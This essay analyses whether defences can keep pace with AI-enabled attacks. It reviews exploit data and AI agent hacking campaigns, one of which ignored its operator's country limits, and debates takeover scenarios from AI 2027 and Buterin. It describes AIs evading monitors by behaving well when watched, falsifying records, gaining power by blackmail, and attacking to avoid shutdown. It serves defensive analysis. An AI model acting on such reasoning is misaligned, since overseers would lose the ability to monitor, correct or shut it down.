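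Organisations take a median of 87 days to patch an exploited flaw, slightly longer than the 80-day median, according to Moody's figures in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026). The two medians come from different data, but they suggest that many organisations patch after the attacks have started. Attacks can start much sooner. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the first known attempts to exploit the PHP flaws after their disclosure came within 19 minutes.

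The number of flaws attackers exploit has grown much more slowly than the number found. Garrity counted 10 per cent more newly exploited flaws than in the previous six months, but 45 per cent more CVEs. Google found that attackers had exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed between January and August 2026. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) puts the total for those months at 141 exploited flaws, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds. Most of the growth was in flaws that were already public, as we would expect if AI were helping attackers to read patches.

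### Whether attackers use what AI finds

By November, 2 of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic were known to have been exploited. In Garrity's data, the number of flaws exploited is about 1.4 per cent of the number published. At that rate, we would expect about six of the 442 to have been exploited. By Google's narrower count, we would expect one. The Anthropic flaws therefore don't seem unusually attractive to attackers, but many were only a few months old, and attacks often come later.

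Garrity's wider sample in July gave a similar result. Attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3 per cent. He concluded that people had exaggerated the danger of using AI to find flaws, and that early access to strong models was more likely to help defenders.

Google's data gives some reason to disagree. Half of the flaws that Google believed AI had found would let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer, compared with 26 per cent of the rest. This may be because researchers point AI at the most important software. In one case, an AI agent working for defenders found a flaw in a BeyondTrust remote-access product. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were using it within a week.

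None of these counts measures attackers' own discoveries well. A criminal who uses AI to find a flaw won't report it to a public catalogue, and victims may never learn how he got in.

### Attacks that AI has carried out

AI's skill at hacking has grown quickly in tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated in late 2025 that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. The jumps AISI saw in April 2026 suggest progress has since sped up. But AISI's simulated company network had nobody defending it, so records of real attacks are better evidence of what AI can do against defenders.

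Ezra and Zhang describe the largest well-documented case, which began on 31 August 2026. One operator directed a few hundred AI agents to attack PaperCut, a program that manages printers in schools and offices. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws that had become public four days earlier. They broke into their first victim less than four hours after starting work, and into 11 organisations in 26 seconds the next morning. They eventually reached 395 organisations in 48 countries, half of them schools. Ezra and Zhang say that the agents ran on a cheap open-weight model and ignored an order to avoid 28 countries.

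This campaign combined several of the attacker's advantages. The flaws were public, many victims hadn't patched them, and the operator needed neither a leading model nor anyone's permission. But the campaign also showed that ordinary defences still help. Eurasia Review notes that the attacker gained full administrative control at only 12 of the organisations, and that a web firewall stopped at least one attempt.

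In November, Google reported finding a system called exploit_agent on a server its owner had left open. The system compared versions of popular website software, worked out what each patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and attacked sites that hadn't updated. Hindustan Times quotes Google's researchers as saying this was the first time they had seen attackers use AI to find flaws and break in "without a human in the loop". The server held stolen data, so some attacks presumably worked, but Google didn't show that every exploit succeeded or that every break-in was fully automatic.

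These cases are recent, and they may not be typical. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises the break-ins that Google's Mandiant unit investigated in 2025, attributes the vast majority to human and organisational failures rather than directly to AI. Attackers got in through exploits in 32 per cent of intrusions and by tricking employees over the phone in 11 per cent. Even perfect patching would therefore have left open most of the routes that attackers used that year.

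Attackers often succeeded before AI. In *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, Healey (2021) argued that they had held the advantage across the internet for decades, and that only innovations on a similar scale would reverse it. Automatic updates and safer programming languages could work on that scale, unlike helping one hospital at a time.

### Whether losing once is enough

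An AI that wanted to take power could ignore the law, while an AI that defends people would have to act through owners who must obey it. A security company can protect its customers' computers but usually can't legally break into the machine that is attacking them. The police may have to wait for a crime before they can act and stop at their country's border, and an army that acts abroad could start a war. The hostile AI could steal money, hijack servers and blackmail people into helping it.

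The AI could also choose where to attack. Defenders often rely on several imperfect layers. If an attack has to pass three independent layers and each stops 80 per cent of attacks, fewer than one in 100 gets through. But suppose there are five separate ways to take over the world, such as a cyberattack or an engineered plague, and defenders have a 90 per cent chance of blocking each. The chance that they block all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. If the AI needs only one success, excellent cybersecurity won't make up for poor protection against disease.

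This reasoning is valid, but it assumes that the AI could win by a single route. An AI that seized the power grid would still face people who could operate switches by hand. One that released a plague would need a way to keep its data centres running after the engineers fell ill. If most takeover plans require success in several areas, defenders have several chances to stop each one.

Defenders also benefit from obeying the law. They can hire staff openly, buy computers and ask a telephone company for help, while a fugitive AI has to hide. Governments could give defensive AI systems wider powers in an emergency, although those powers would be dangerous if someone misused them or the systems proved untrustworthy.

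Nobody knows how many routes to a takeover would require an attacker to succeed only once. An engineered virus is the most worrying candidate, because it spreads without access to anyone's network and could weaken every other defence by making the people who run those defences ill. This is a strong reason to spend money on clean air and early detection, even while software flaws get most of the attention.

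## Which defences still count against a stronger AI

Whether defences built with near-term AI will still count against much stronger systems (premise 7) depends partly on the kind of defence. Fixed defences depend on something an attacker can't change by thinking harder, such as the laws of physics or the amount of food in a warehouse. For example, an air filter removes about the same share of a virus from a room whether a student or a superintelligence designed the virus. Judging defences have to tell an attack from harmless activity, so a clever enough attacker can disguise the attack.

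| Defence | Kind | How a cleverer attacker might still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a pump controller meets its specification | Fixed | Attack the hardware, or something the specification left out |
| Control system with no outside connection | Fixed | Persuade an employee to plug in an infected device |
| Air filter | Fixed | Use a disease that spreads some other way |
| Stockpile of food or masks | Fixed | Make the emergency outlast it |
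| Spare generators | Fixed | Cut off their fuel |
| Alarm for unusual network traffic | Judging | Make the attack look like ordinary traffic |
| Software that warns of manipulation | Judging | Find an argument that the software accepts |
| AI that monitors another AI | Judging | Behave well whenever the monitor could notice |

### An air filter and a monitor under attack

Suppose air filters throughout a city cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold. A virus with a reproduction number of 3, meaning each infected person infects three others on average, would drop to 0.75, and the outbreak would shrink. A cleverer attacker might design a virus with a reproduction number of 6, which the filters would reduce to 1.5. The outbreak would grow, but much more slowly than in a city without filters. To do as much damage as the first virus does in an unprotected city, the attacker would need a virus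 with a reproduction number of 12.

Viliam, a commenter under Kokotajlo's post, suggested how a superintelligence could get round the filters. It could make people who prepare for disasters look foolish, so that few people bought filters. It could also sell filters that stop every virus except its own, keep a list of everyone who owned a good filter, and poison the drinking water on the day of the attack. The selective filter is the least plausible part, because an ordinary filter traps particles by size and movement and can't recognise a particular virus. The other tactics could work without defeating the filter, but the AI would already need great influence over shops, records and public opinion.

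Monitoring can fail much more completely. Suppose a program catches 99 per cent of known attacks on the water company's network. An attacker with a copy of the program can test new attacks in private and use only one that passes. If one in 100 passes, he needs about 100 attempts, and the 99 per cent success rate no longer protects the company. Practising on a copy of an air filter would help him much less, because the same physics governs the next filter.

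*AI 2027* describes this kind of failure when an AI called Agent-3 tests its more capable successor, Agent-4. The tests are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's real work, so it recognises them and behaves well. Probes that look for deceptive thoughts inside Agent-4 raise alarms, but some are false, and the company can't tell which are real. By the time Agent-5 arrives, two of the three models watching it are obsolete and the third is on its side. The scenario is fiction, so we can't use it to estimate how likely such a failure is. But by July 2026, real agents far weaker than Agent-5 had already falsified some of their own records.

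Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", partly because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack. An AI that hijacks an air filter can only switch it off, whereas one that hijacks a city's cameras can see where everyone is. Kokotajlo agreed that armour is better where it's possible, but pointed out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since nobody could wear body armour all the time. He thought superintelligence was a similar case, so the most powerful AIs themselves have to be trustworthy.

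### Buterin's argument against a clean victory

Consensus-1 begins its attack in *AI 2027* by releasing a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030. They infect almost everyone before a chemical spray triggers them, and drones kill most of the survivors. Buterin's reply has four steps:

1. The leading AI's power grows enormously while everyone else's defences stand still.
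2. Yet in the same scenario, medicine can cure cancer and even ageing by 2029. Technology that advanced should also give people much better defences.
3. If defences improve too, the AI is unlikely to win cleanly by killing nearly everyone in one sudden attack.
4. A high probability that an attack would at least partly fail would deter an AI that already has a powerful position to lose.

For the third step, he relies on routine sequencing, clean air and the other measures in his 18-fold estimate. He thinks sequencing would also expose an attack that combined several diseases with chemicals. He concedes that these measures don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules, which immune systems might not recognise). He argues that neither could produce such a sudden victory and that it is easier to see how to defend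 against them, but he doesn't describe the defences.

Buterin is not equally confident about the three preconditions he attached to this argument:

- **Local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control run physical security.** He thinks this could go either way. Governments might all depend on one large supplier, or they might choose locally developed and open-source systems.
- **Consensus-1 can't hack everyone's defences at once.** This depends on his claim that cybersecurity will eventually favour defence. The scenario has 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If even they couldn't produce secure code, he says, we should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as the scenario claims.
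- **Consensus-1 doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.** If time is too short to give everyone an AI analyst that warns of manipulation, he thinks it may be enough to equip politicians, civil servants and key company staff.

The second precondition has the best technical support, at least for small and stable programs, though the limits of proofs still apply. The third is the weakest because it depends on a judging defence, and an analyst slightly less capable than the AI it is judging might miss the arguments that matter.

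In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a scientist at RAND lends some outside support to the claim that killing everyone would be hard. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* summarises RAND's finding as "possible but extremely difficult", with pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war. But Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI already in control could take centuries to kill the survivors. Preventing an AI from killing everyone in its first attack therefore helps only if the survivors can still stop it.

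### When partial failure deters

Whether the fourth step works depends on what the AI would lose. If a failed attack would leave it with nothing, attacking is worthwhile only if

*chance of success × value of winning > value of holding back*

Suppose an AI values complete control at 100, its present position at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It will attack only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent, so defences that lower that chance from 90 to 50 per cent will deter it. But if it expects people to shut it down next month, holding back is worth almost nothing, and it may attack even with a 10 per cent chance of success. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* describes such gambles as plausible and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord making a similar point about models that know their makers will soon replace them.

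The AI may also value winning far more than its present position. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes two hostile AIs that are less cautious than most people because winning could eventually give them whole galaxies. If an AI values its present position at 1 on the same scale, any chance of winning above 1 per cent makes an attempt worthwhile.

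In that scenario, the two AIs put their chance of a takeover at 10 per cent. They can't improve it by waiting, because an American AI loyal to humans will soon overtake them. They try to provoke a world war, but the United States responds with restraint, and they offer a deal instead. Humanity keeps Earth and a quarter of the rest of the universe, and the hostile AIs take the other three quarters. The hostile AIs would probably have lost a war, but they get these terms because the American side fears the destruction more than they do. Better protection against their biological weapons might have weakened that threat and left humanity with a larger share.

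Deterrence also appears in *AI 2027*. In December 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it gathers power quietly instead. Consensus-1 later waits unusually long to make sure it will succeed, and attacks about two and a half years after Agent-5 first held back. People waste that time because each peaceful week makes them trust the AI more. An AI that expects its chances to improve will wait only until they do, so deterrence by partial failure mainly gives people more time.

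### Attacks nobody has listed

In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Demski objected that Buterin considers biological weapons, hacking and persuasion one by one and finds that each might fail, whereas a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any people can think of.

Some fixed defences work without anyone predicting the attack, which partly answers Demski's objection. A town with a month's food and its own generators can survive a month without deliveries or mains electricity, whatever the cause. Clean air helps against any airborne disease, even one nobody has imagined. But no list of fixed defences covers everything, and Buterin's own essay leaves mirror life and tiny drones largely to later work. The objection remains unanswered for a true superintelligence, but it is much weaker for an AI only somewhat more capable than people, which might have to rely on methods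 that experts already know.

### All the best AIs on one side

Kokotajlo didn't accept that *AI 2027* contradicts itself. He expects rival companies to have merged or failed by then, so hostile AIs would develop nearly all the new medicines. The second-strongest AI, which Buterin expects to install the filters and sensors, would be on the same side as the strongest.

The United States could protect itself by using AIs from different companies in different parts of its military. Kokotajlo expected that it would not, because doing so would slow its race with China, its leaders would already trust OpenBrain's AI, and that AI would be superhumanly good at lobbying. Finnveden doubted that separate suppliers would be enough, since their AIs might all be hostile and work together.

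Buterin replies that people can still prevent this concentration. He argues that racing to build a single dominant AI makes everyone less safe, because nobody could counter it if it turned out to be hostile. He thinks opposing open-weight AI becomes riskier for the same reason. Kokotajlo agreed with both points, so his objection is a prediction that power will become concentrated. That had not yet happened at the start of 2026, when AI Futures Project saw several companies competing for the lead.

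In response to the argument about hostile AIs joining forces, Davidson suggested that people might find it easier than the AIs to make deals, because people can use courts and contracts to make their promises believable. AIs plotting to break the law have less reason to trust one another, much as revolutionaries often turn on their allies after winning. Finnveden replied that he thought people were less than 50 per cent likely to make a generous offer, even if it would prevent a takeover. Davidson pointed out that only a few people would have to agree, and that some AIs might settle for a modest share.

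These answers give some hope if there are several independent AIs and at least one is trustworthy, but little in the scenario Kokotajlo describes, where one side already controls the companies, the advice the government gets and most of the robots. His objection still holds in that scenario, and Buterin largely concedes this by making independent local security his first precondition.

### Defences that arrive too late

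Yudkowsky, who said he hadn't yet read Buterin's essay, doubted that protective tools would come first. He pointed to the lack of an AI for people with chatbot-induced delusions. He also said that even after the disaster of Covid, governments didn't shut down gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, or invest heavily in fast defences.

Buterin's essay partly answers Yudkowsky's objection. People will pay for protection against scams, so a market can support some AI analysts before anyone needs them against a superintelligence. He cites a Taiwanese app that checks messages on the user's own phone. Firefox's 271 repairs are better evidence that defence can come first, but few organisations are in Mozilla's position. The objection is strongest where nobody has a product to sell, such as far-UVC lamps in schools, and only a large installation programme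 would answer it there.

### Whether hardening could be enough

Replying to a survey about resilience, Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, makes the broader objection that other resilience efforts are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. He expects AI to surpass human intelligence in roughly five years unless people change course, and thinks extinction or complete disempowerment could be more likely than not. He therefore wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI, and says other measures may reduce the risk "but not to an acceptable level".

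Krueger was not replying to Buterin, who also wants to slow superintelligence down and thinks it would be less risky in ten years than in three. If hardening reduced the chance of extinction from 50 to 40 per cent, it would save 800 million lives on average in a world of eight billion people, so the work would be far from meaningless. But no sensible government would accept a 40 per cent chance of extinction if it could avoid it. Hardening is therefore still worth doing despite Krueger's objection, but the objection is a good reason not to rely on it alone. Neither Buterin nor Davidson shows that defences could make the remaining risk acceptable.

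### Delay, warning and a higher cost of attack

Hardening could make a takeover slower, easier to notice and harder to carry out, even if it can't defeat a superintelligence. A town with 30 days of food gives engineers 30 days to restore the electricity. A control system with no outside connection forces the attacker to recruit or deceive an employee, who might report it. These advantages matter most against an AI that attacks early because it expects to be shut down. Such an AI won't be deterred, but it will probably be weaker than one that can wait, so ordinary defences have a better chance of stopping it.

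Suppose a takeover plan has four secret steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of going unnoticed. The whole plan then has about an 81 per cent chance of going unnoticed. If backup power, local water supplies and independent police forces raise the number of steps to twelve, that chance falls to about 54 per cent. An AI clever enough to go unnoticed 99 per cent of the time at each step would still have about an 89 per cent chance of completing all twelve in secret.

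A warning also has to reach people who can still act on it. In *AI 2027*, a few people notice that Agent-5 is gathering power, but the evidence is circumstantial and others dismiss them as conspiracy theorists. A failed attack on a well-defended city would be much harder to dismiss. If governments had already agreed who could shut down the data centres, they might manage it before the next attack.
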